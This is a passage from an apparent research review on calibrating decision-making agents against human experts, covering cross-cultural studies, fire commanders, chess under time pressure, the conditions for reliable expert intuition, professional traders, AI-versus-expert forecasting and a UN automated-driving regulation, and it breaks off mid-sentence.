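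This is the hardest case to classify. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the remote Hadza have a λ near 1 for such goods, the other Hadza have a higher λ, and the groups differ only in that value. Apicella and colleagues also mention a theory that people resist trades that look bad next to a usual price, a rule that someone who has never dealt with prices couldn't follow. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because tourism brought money, paid work and new goods at the same time. The economist John List found no endowment effect among experienced sports card traders, so more contact with markets doesn't always strengthen the effect.

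### Deciding alone or asking for advice

The broadest of these comparisons found that most participants in every country preferred to rely on their own judgement. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a neighbour plant a field if their own harvest would suffer. Participants said whether they would follow their gut feeling, reason it through themselves, take friends' advice or take the most common advice from strangers. In the main round, the share who chose one of the first two options ranged from 69 percent in China to 87 percent in Slovakia. It was about 72 percent in two Indigenous communities in the Amazon.

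Where people lived accounted for 3 percent of the variation in these preferences, while differences between individuals accounted for 20 percent and the dilemma for 8 percent. Grossmann compares culture to a "volume knob" on the inner voice in the University of Waterloo's *People disregard advice when making tough decisions*. People wanted advice in about 24 percent of purely personal choices but only 8.5 percent of choices that set their own interests against someone else's. A designer deciding how often an agent should consult others would therefore learn more from the type of decision than from the country.

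However, these are only stated preferences. Participants expected other people in their culture to ask friends for advice about as often as to rely on intuition or reasoning. Either they misjudge others or they ask for more advice than they admit. If the second explanation is right, an agent calibrated to the stated preferences would consult others too rarely.

Other large projects also suggest modest differences. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology experiments with samples from 36 countries and territories, and the size of an effect depended more on the experiment than on where they ran it. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) used eye tracking to study how people decide when dealing with their own group and with outsiders. Measures of a country's culture and material security explained little of the variation in decision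 time or in how much information people inspected. Countries may still differ, but a designer can't predict those differences from the usual national indicators.

### Whether the tasks are comparable

Answers from two countries can differ because of how the questions were asked, even if the people make decisions the same way. Hsee and Weber had one translator put their questions into Chinese and another translate them back into English to catch changes in meaning. They also replaced each dollar with one yuan, because students in both cities spent about 300 a month in their own currency. Their investment questions used percentage returns, which avoided the need to convert currencies.

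Rating scales are harder to compare across cultures. Chinese students might have given investments lower risk ratings because they prefer lower numbers. Weber and Hsee reply that the gap varied from one investment to another, which a uniform preference for lower numbers would not produce.

The same experiment can also mean different things to different groups. According to the *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), Apicella offered the Hadza the biscuits and lighters on her last day in each camp, when researchers normally hand out parting gifts. Those who sell bows to tourists may have seen the offer to swap as a deal, while those in remote camps may have seen it as part of a gift. The gap between the camps was 32 percentage points when she handed the item over first, and 21 when both items stayed on the ground and a coin toss decided ownership.

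Studies of the same named bias can measure different things. In contrast to Yates and colleagues, *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice* (2024) reports that Chinese participants were less overconfident than Americans. This may be because "overconfidence" covers both being too sure of an answer and ranking oneself too high. Yates and colleagues cite a study of the second kind, in which 93 percent of American drivers and 69 percent of Swedish drivers considered themselves more skilful than the median driver in the room. A correction for one kind of overconfidence may be wrong for the other.

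The language of the questions also matters. *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish. Language alone produced a difference in accuracy like the one between cultures, so translating a questionnaire may change the answers the same people give.

Researchers can test some of this by checking for *measurement invariance*, which holds when people with the same level of a trait give the same answers whatever group they belong to. *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* (2026) recommends such tests before comparing measures of bias across countries. For a fitted agent, the closest equivalent is to check whether the choice model predicts people equally well in each place. Weber and Hsee compared two models of each student's prices for investments. The first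 combined an investment's average payoff with the student's own risk rating and explained 38 percent of the variation in prices on average. The second replaced the risk rating with the statistical variance of the outcomes and explained 28 percent. The share of students whose prices fitted the first model better did not differ significantly between the four countries. If a model had fitted well in three countries and badly in the fourth, the designer would have reason to suspect that people there used a different rule or understood the task differently.

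## How do experts decide under time pressure, and what do novices do differently?

Experienced people under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, think of an action that usually works there, and take it unless they can see that it would fail. Novices lack the experience of similar situations that makes an expert's first idea a good one. If a designer gives an agent the expert's short search without this experience, the agent will act on its first idea even when that idea is bad.

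Much of the evidence comes from *naturalistic decision making*, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings. According to *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, these settings involve vague goals, high stakes, uncertainty, time pressure, changing circumstances and team constraints. Researchers deliberately leave most of these out of experiments with gambles.

### Interviews with fire commanders

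The best-known study in the field, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), is based on interviews with 26 fire commanders who had between 12 and 37 years of experience. The researchers had expected commanders to be so short of time that they would compare only two options, and thought this a radical guess. Each commander described a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the commander had noticed, wanted and considered at each step.

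The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute each. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so unlike the others that the table shows it separately.

| How the commander chose | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 |
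| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The commanders made 88 percent of their decisions without comparing options. When they did compare, they usually chose based on one consideration. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

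Most officers did not feel that they had made decisions. The interviewers checked that a choice had existed by asking what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest an option themselves. This complicates estimating choice precision (β) from such records, because the softmax rule requires a value for every option. A designer would have to supply options that the officer never considered, and the fitted β would depend on which ones the designer chose.

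### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision model*. In this model, the commander matches cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the age of the building, to a *prototype*, a type of situation formed from many similar experiences. The prototype includes expectations about what will happen next and a queue of actions, with the most typical one first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action, a step known as *mental simulation*. The commander then gives the order, adjusts the action to remove a flaw, or rejects it and moves to the next.

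The model explains how people come up with a workable option quickly, which Simon's account of satisficing did not. The agent in the earlier example considers options in random order and examines five on average before finding a good one. An expert first considers the options most likely to work, and so can stop after one with the same aspiration level.

A captain's response to a fire in an apartment building shows the steps in order. He answered a call about a basement fire and saw no smoke or flames from outside. In the basement he found the laundry chute alight, with flames rising past the ceiling. He recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft, which firefighters usually attack from above. The call had come in only minutes earlier, so he expected the fire to still be low in the building and planned to send a hose to the second floor. He did not consider fighting it from the basement or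 evacuating the building.

His expectations then proved wrong one after another, as crews reported that the fire had already passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. When the captain walked round to the front, he saw flames along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute, hit the top and spread along the corridor. He therefore changed his goal from putting the fire out to getting people out, and called for more crews to search the building and protect the front stairs. About 20 people left safely.

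A commander who had compared attacking the fire with evacuating might have moved the residents sooner, but could easily have given the same order, because nothing the captain could see at first suggested that they were in danger.

Later versions of the model distinguish three cases, which *Naturalistic Decision-Making in Sport* (Bossard, Kérivel and colleagues, 2022) describes as levels of experiencing a situation. In a *simple match*, the person recognises the situation and takes the first adequate action. When the situation is unfamiliar, they have to *diagnose* it first. When the situation is clear but the action is doubtful, they evaluate the action by simulating it mentally.

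Diagnosis can start with a sense that something is wrong. In one of the interviews, a captain sprayed water on flames at the back of a house, but the room stayed hot and was strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", whereas Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit the usual pattern.

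A rescue from a motorway bridge shows how an expert evaluates actions one at a time. A woman lay semi-conscious and face down across the metal supports of a road sign. The officer in charge considered the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, could find no simple way to adapt it, and then chose a firefighter's ladder belt, which fastens from behind. He decided in less than a minute. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope, which he had not considered because ropes had gone out of use as rescue tools.

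Experts can use mental simulation to reject a bad option, but it doesn't help them find a good one they haven't thought of. *Recognition/metacognition*, an extension of the model that *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) summarises, adds a step in which experts criticise and check their first reading of an unusual situation. An agent with that step would be more likely to notice that it had misread the situation, but would take longer to decide.

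### Checking the interviews against video

The interviews depend on memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier, and people may forget options they considered for a few seconds. The researchers also had to infer much of the coding, and they did not formally test whether two coders would agree. Klein and colleagues said they were offering hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model. However, the interviewers asked about deliberation first and looked for other explanations only when officers denied it, so any pressure to please the interviewers should have led officers to report comparing options more often.

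Another weakness is that the study used rank and years of service as proxies for skill, and some fire departments picked the officers themselves. The study also recorded how commanders decided without measuring how good their decisions were, and some of the incidents included errors of judgment. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (2015) questions whether people are the best decision makers at a fire.

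Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, relied less on memory by fitting head cameras to 23 commanders from six British fire services and recording 33 incidents. Two of the researchers, both experienced fire officers, coded each stretch of activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. The commanders watched their footage within a day and explained what they had been thinking.

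Under British guidance, commanders were expected to assess, then plan, then act. In practice, they usually went straight from assessment to action, an average of 78 percent of the time at each commander's first recorded incident. The pattern was similar at incidents with no urgency, which suggests that time pressure is not the only reason experts skip planning. But the study had only 9 to 13 incidents of each type, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

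The recordings give less support to mental simulation, because commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating what would happen next before they acted. This doesn't refute the model, since a camera can't capture a brief, unspoken thought. But the evidence that experts imagine their actions in advance still comes mainly from their own recollections.

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also cite a Scandinavian study by Rake and Njå, in which 22 commanders at real incidents appeared to react and follow procedure more than reflect. The researchers saw more deliberation when they gave hypothetical incidents to 28 commanders. A designer who uses questionnaires about imagined emergencies to limit an agent's deliberation may therefore allow more of it than experts use in real ones.

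### The first move in chess

Decisions are easier to evaluate in chess than in firefighting, because a computer can score every chess move, while nobody can rerun a fire to see whether a different command would have worked better. Chess players also have Elo ratings, which range from below 1000 for beginners to above 2500 for grandmasters.

If experts decide mainly by recognizing familiar situations, the first move they think of should be a good one. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) found this in 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters. The players named about three moves per position, and quality fell from the first to the second to the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players who were mostly weaker but still good. Their first moves were not clearly better than their later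 ones. An agent that always takes its first idea may therefore need to draw its ideas from players well above ordinary club level. But both studies used the same four positions, so the level at which first ideas become reliable could differ in other positions.

Strong players also know when not to trust their first move. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. On easy positions, the stronger players (average rating 2194) kept their first move 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the weaker players (average rating 1836). On hard positions, the stronger players kept it 22 percent of the time and the weaker players 25 percent. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially on the hard positions.

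An early experiment suggested that experts decide almost as well when they have to hurry. Calderwood, one of the researchers on the fire study, and two colleagues compared three chess masters with three weaker players. The weaker players played worse in *blitz*, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, but the masters did not. However, the expert who judged the moves could not tell the two groups apart even in slow games, where the masters should nearly always beat the weaker players. If the expert's judgments missed such a large difference in skill, they could easily have missed the effect of hurrying too.

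Vidulich and Tsang's own results suggest the opposite. They compared games by the same 20 grandmasters at about three minutes and about 7.5 seconds per move. For each move, they measured how much worse it was than the computer's best move, in units worth roughly one pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in the slower games to 0.38 in the faster ones, and 18 of the 20 players got worse. A designer calibrating an agent against grandmasters would therefore get an average loss almost twice as large from their blitz games as from their slower games.

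Burns found that players' results in blitz tournaments accounted for between 64 and 81 percent of the variation in their ranking by ordinary ratings. This can be true even if players get worse under time pressure, because the best players stay at the top if everyone gets worse by a similar amount. Burns's result shows that fast processes help to separate strong players from weak ones, but setting an agent's time limit depends on whether fast play is as good as slow play, which the result doesn't show.

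In world championship chess games, Vidulich and Tsang found that moves made in under a minute usually had a smaller average loss than slower ones, presumably because the champions moved fast when the position was easy. But just before the deadline for the fortieth move, they had to hurry whatever the position, and the loss on fast moves rose sharply. A designer might want to copy how these players divide their time, which a single limit per move would prevent.

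### What novices lack

Novices miss cues that experts use, and they may not know which ones to look for. One of Klein's commanders tested a factory roof with his feet, found it spongy and ordered his crew off, because the fire was probably right below. To an inexperienced firefighter, any roof can feel spongy. The same commander knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of water reaching the heart of a fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was further inside, which a novice watching the same smoke might not have realized.

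However, the study interviewed no novices. Its descriptions of them come from what experienced officers, or the researchers, thought a beginner would do. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the pumping station fire, where experts were effectively beginners. An oil tank had ruptured, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high, and the crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They compared options at 8 of 22 decision points (36 percent), versus 7 percent in the other incidents. They argued for two days, spent the third planning, and made progress when they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what to do.

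This change probably had other causes besides unfamiliarity. The crews mostly decided in groups, which have to discuss options aloud, and they had days instead of seconds to decide. Still, the consultants' quick response suggests that the difference came from experience with that type of fire rather than general decision-making skill.

The number of options considered is a weaker sign of expertise than it might appear. In Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's chess studies, top players and amateurs examined similar numbers of positions and looked about equally far ahead. Among the British commanders, who had held their current posts for between a month and 18 years, experience in the role had almost no correlation (−0.04) with going straight from assessment to action. Nearly all of them went straight to action most of the time, so a correlation would be hard to detect, but the newer ones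 were evidently not stopping to list alternatives.

After forming a plan, more experienced commanders were more likely to carry it out, while less experienced ones were more likely to reassess the situation. The correlation was modest overall (0.38) but very strong (0.90) in the 11 incidents that combined high risk with time pressure. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not assess the quality of the decisions, so the experienced commanders may have been more confident without deciding any better.

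### A cap on options

Suppose a designer reads the fire study and limits an agent to one option per decision. In an invented example, an expert's first idea is good enough nine times in ten and a novice's three times in ten. With the expert's ideas the agent acts well 90 percent of the time, and with the novice's ideas 30 percent. If each further idea is an independent try and the agent can recognise a good one, its chance of finding one among n novice ideas is

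1 − 0.7ⁿ.

The agent then needs seven ideas to pass 90 percent. Raising the cap to seven would hardly change the agent with expert ideas, which would stop after about 1.1 on average. The calculation also overstates the novice's performance, because recognising a good option takes experience too. The number of options means little unless we also know what knowledge produced them, as with the search budgets inferred from chess players.

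To copy how experts decide, an agent built on the recognition model needs a library of situations with their cues, expectations and usual actions. It also needs a way to simulate an action and a rule for what to do when nothing matches. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, turned the fire interviews into the *critical decision method*, a technique for collecting this kind of knowledge. Interviews can't collect all of it, because nobody can describe some cues exactly, such as the feel of a spongy roof.

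Game-playing programs partly resemble human experts. Vidulich and Tsang cite work by Schrittwieser and colleagues that combined search with reinforcement learning. They liken search to deliberation and reinforcement learning to pattern recognition. Across chess, shogi, Go and Atari games, the combination did better than either method alone, which supports pairing recognition with checking. But these programs learn their patterns by trial and error and can search far more positions than a person, so their success gives no reason to copy a human limit on search.

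What to do when a situation matches no stored pattern may be the hardest thing for an agent to learn from experts. Under British guidance, firefighters are to follow standard procedures at routine incidents and use their own discretion at unprecedented ones. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* describes a test of 43 experienced firefighters with two scenarios, only one of which justified departing from procedure, for instance to save a life. Only five used discretion as the scenarios required. An agent that learned from the other 38 when to depart from its stored patterns would often have done so at the wrong time or not at all.

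## When is expert judgment good enough to copy?

Expert judgment is worth copying when a situation contains reliable signs of what will happen and the experts have had many chances to learn those signs. Long experience doesn't guarantee either condition. In some fields, experienced professionals predict no better than newspaper readers or a simple formula, and an agent calibrated against them would repeat their errors.

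### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Gary Klein, who led the fire commander study, has mostly studied experts who succeed, while Daniel Kahneman mostly ran experiments in which people's intuitions failed. They expected to disagree about many things, but report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed about most of them. Both accept Simon's view that skilled intuition, like the fire commanders', is recognition.

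An expert's intuition can be reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the cues a person can notice have a stable relationship with what happens next. The person must also have had a good chance to learn those cues, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they look for infections, because infected infants show real cues and a nurse who sees many sick infants can learn them. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found that the nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. By asking about particular cases, the researchers identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

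Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information could reliably predict how a share will perform, the price would already reflect it. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but most of it reflects luck. Some will do well by chance and become overconfident, so a designer who calibrates an agent against last year's most successful stock pickers may be copying only their luck.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at finding favourable bets. A designer should therefore judge experts over many decisions.

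Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for such a record. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. Even a good record can mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease, but an agent trained on his records would have learned to trust his judgment.

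The two conditions are also circular if the only evidence that an environment is irregular is that experts do badly in it. A designer needs a separate test, such as whether a formula can predict the outcomes from the available information. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee skill either. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they often neglected important variables and gave too much weight to appearance.

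### Where experts do well and badly

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different fields. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same, while decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein list the occupations he reviewed.

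| Evidence on performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

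Shanteau found that experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they were judging did not change. For example, a grain inspector can compare a judgment with a laboratory measurement of the same sample. But a personnel selector has to predict how someone will behave over several years, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

People in the last row's occupations are good at some of their tasks and bad at others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise* and believe is the rule in most professions. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know which companies will prosper without knowing which shares are underpriced. A designer should choose the task before choosing the experts, because evidence that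 physicians are good at one diagnosis doesn't justify copying them on another.

### Experience that did not help

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he began to wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated and experienced experts predicted political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers.

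Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor long-term political forecasts that Tetlock found to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, finding better experts won't give a designer reliable long-term political judgment to copy. Tetlock's result doesn't show that forecasts over a few months are equally poor.

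In decades of studies, clinicians have rarely predicted outcomes better than simple statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Grove and colleagues (2000) later analysed 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

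Most of the tasks behind these results were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, so the results don't mean that clinicians are incompetent. Formulas are better at finding weak cues, and they use them the same way every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

An experiment by Goldberg (1970) shows how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's own judgments from 11 scores. He then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

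A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinician's judgments are the sum of a consistent rule and random noise, the two vary equally, and the noise has nothing to do with the patient's condition. The correlation between the judgments and the true diagnosis is then

correlation for the judgments = correlation for the rule / √2.

If the clinician's rule alone correlates 0.40 with the truth, the clinician's noisy judgments correlate only 0.28. A designer who copies the rule without the noise gets the higher correlation, but one who also matches the clinician's choice precision, β, puts the noise back. Copying an expert's usual reasoning can therefore give better results than copying the expert's behaviour.

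Replacing experts with a formula that copies their judgments works only when their departures from the formula are mostly noise. Goldberg's clinicians saw only test scores, so they couldn't use information the formula lacked. But a formula fitted to what hospitals routinely recorded about infants would have missed the unrecorded cues that nurses used.

### Professionals in economic experiments

Economists often ask whether professionals would avoid the errors that students make. Fréchette (2015) covers the literature on this question in *Laboratory experiments*, a handbook chapter on professionals and students. Experiments with traders and chess players show that a person's job title is a poor predictor of whether they will avoid these errors.

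Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, tested 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. *Myopic loss aversion* means that people who dislike losses take less risk when they check their results more often. In each of nine rounds, players received 100 units and chose how many to bet. They had a two-thirds chance of losing the amount they bet and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times that amount. With linear values, each unit bet is worth

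(1/3) × 2.5 − (2/3) × λ,

which is positive if λ, the weight on losses, is below 1.25. Someone who considers three rounds together comes out behind only if all three bets lose, which happens 8 times in 27. The bets are then attractive at any λ below about 1.56. An agent with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse these bets one at a time but accept them in threes.

Half the players in each group bet and saw the result every round. The others chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

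| Average bet out of 100 | One round at a time | Three rounds at a time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45.6 | 74.3 | 28.7 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |

Haigh and List expected the traders to be much less affected than the students, but the effect on the traders was more than twice as large. The groups differed mainly when they bet on three rounds at once. When they bet on one round at a time, the traders bet slightly less than the students, but chance could explain the gap.

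Each unit bet gained a sixth of a unit on average, so betting all 100 units gave the highest average return, 16.7 per round. Traders who bet one round at a time could expect to gain 7.6 per round, compared with 8.5 for students. An agent calibrated on those traders would therefore do slightly worse than one calibrated on the students, despite the traders' experience. The result probably isn't limited to the laboratory, since *Myopic Loss Aversion* reports that a field experiment also found the effect among professional traders.

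Experience evidently doesn't protect people from every loss-related bias. List's experienced sports card traders showed no endowment effect, but the Chicago traders were more sensitive than students to how often they saw their results. Traders get quick feedback on each trade, but may get very little on how much frequent checking costs them over a career.

The chess experiments used the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. In the version that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used in *Checkmate*, the first player can stop at once and get $4, leaving the second with $1. If the first player passes and the second stops, the first gets $2 and the second $8. The sums keep growing, and if both players pass every time, the first gets $256 and the second $64.

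At the sixth and last decision, the second player earns $64 more by stopping than by passing. A first player who expects this should stop one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, implies that the first player should stop immediately. In an early experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, only about 5 percent did.

Chess players are used to reasoning backwards from future positions, so they might be expected to stop at the first move of the centipede game. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 percent of highly ranked players did so, as did every grandmaster. Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment as closely as they could with players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 percent stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did.

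Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play a game that tests backward induction more directly. Players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57 percent of games, a player brought the total to 10 and then to every later multiple of 10. Fifteen people played perfectly both in this game and in a version that allowed numbers from 1 to 10. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

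These players could reason backwards, so they must have had other reasons for passing. One is that passing paid well, since first players who passed at the start earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for stopping. Cooperation is also common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree in advance to draw or to split the prize money. One grandmaster explained that the opponent was a friend who could be trusted.

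Nobody has fully explained why the two experiments gave such different results. Players' expectations of each other probably matter, since Palacios-Huerta and Volij found in the laboratory that students played differently against chess players than against other students. An agent calibrated on the first group of grandmasters would always stop immediately, so it would earn $4 against the players in the second experiment and miss the larger sums.

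The players' skill was also narrow. When Levitt and colleagues allowed numbers from 1 to 10, the first player could win by choosing 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and so on. Players followed this sequence from the first move in only 13 percent of games. Round numbers may have helped people see the pattern in the other version. Chess expertise therefore gives little assurance that someone will decide well in a task that only resembles chess.

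### Who counts as an expert?

Researchers don't agree on how to identify an expert. Studies of experts at work usually rely on the opinion of colleagues, while critics compare professionals with the best available formula. A clinician can be the most respected in a hospital, beat every novice and still be less accurate than the formula. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count reproducible superior performance as an element of expertise, but note that many researchers do not. The "traders" in the Chicago experiment even included clerks and exchange employees, whom Haigh and List combined with the people who traded because they found no statistical difference between the groups.

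In one comparison, AI specialists predicted AI progress more accurately than *superforecasters*, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI specialists underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

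Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

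On this subject, specialist knowledge helped more than a good general forecasting record. Tetlock's experts also had specialist knowledge, but they predicted no better than newspaper readers. Todd's comparison is also close to a single test, because most of the predictions depended on whether the same fast trend would continue. If progress had slowed, the most cautious group would have looked the most expert. A designer who ranks groups by their results in one such period may select people for their optimism rather than their judgment.

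### When the agent is already as good

Copying experts can improve an agent that is worse than they are, but it limits one that is better. In forecasting, AI has quickly closed most of the gap with experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026.

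The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. Metaculus's 95 percent interval for the spring results ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The result also depends on which bots and people are compared. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

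Other comparisons put AI close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a likely tie on another set of questions. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models to be as good in its work for clients, though it describes its sample as small. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well it does on others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

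Matching the professionals would have greatly improved a bot in mid-2025, but it would have barely changed the average score of the best bots in summer 2026. A bot that is clearly ahead of the professionals would lose accuracy by matching them. The same could happen in other fields. In the studies by Grove and colleagues, holding the formulas to the clinicians' accuracy would have made them worse in 63 comparisons and better in only 8.

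The cap may still be worthwhile if it prevents rare and serious failures. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of success and stable conditions. An agent can outscore experts while those requirements hold and then fail badly when they don't. Experts may notice that something is wrong, or may never take the harmful action. As with the quantilizer, staying close to what experts do limits such harm.

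Suppose, as an invented example, that an uncapped agent gains 0.1 units more per case than one capped at expert performance, but occasionally causes a disaster that loses 1,000 units and that the experts would have avoided. The cap is worthwhile if it prevents more than one disaster per 10,000 cases. A designer who tests the uncapped agent on 1,000 cases can estimate the everyday gain quite well. But if disasters happen at a rate of one in 10,000 cases, the designer will see no disasters in about 90 percent of such tests. The gain a cap gives up is therefore much easier to measure than the losses it prevents, and a designer who relies on test scores alone will tend to remove the cap too soon.

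Copying experts can't prepare an agent for everything, because experts also lack practice with unprecedented events. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. Genuine experts often recognise that such a situation is abnormal, so it may be more useful to copy their judgment about when to stop and look for help than their next action.

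A cap might also help people supervise an agent, since they can more easily check a decision they might have made themselves. But it won't keep them alert. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of *automation bias*, in which people become more passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in charge.

A designer can reduce the drawbacks of copying experts by limiting the agent's actions but not its predictions. An agent on a neonatal ward could estimate the risk of infection by the most accurate method available, then choose only among actions experienced nurses would take at that level of risk, such as watching the infant, ordering a test or calling a doctor. The designer would have to ask nurses what they would do if they knew the risk. Their past actions were based on their own estimates, so copying those actions would also copy the errors in the estimates.

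## What happens when a regulation defines a reference driver?

A regulator who wants a machine to drive as well as a person has to choose which person and describe that person's driving in numbers. United Nations Regulation 157 does this for motorway driving, with two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. When researchers tested the models on real near-crashes, one usually braked later than the human drivers and the other usually braked earlier. Most of those human drivers were Americans under 35.

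### What the regulation requires

Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers *automated lane-keeping systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways until they prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The amended version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

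Some of its requirements don't depend on human drivers at all. In a *cut-in*, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed v, is more than

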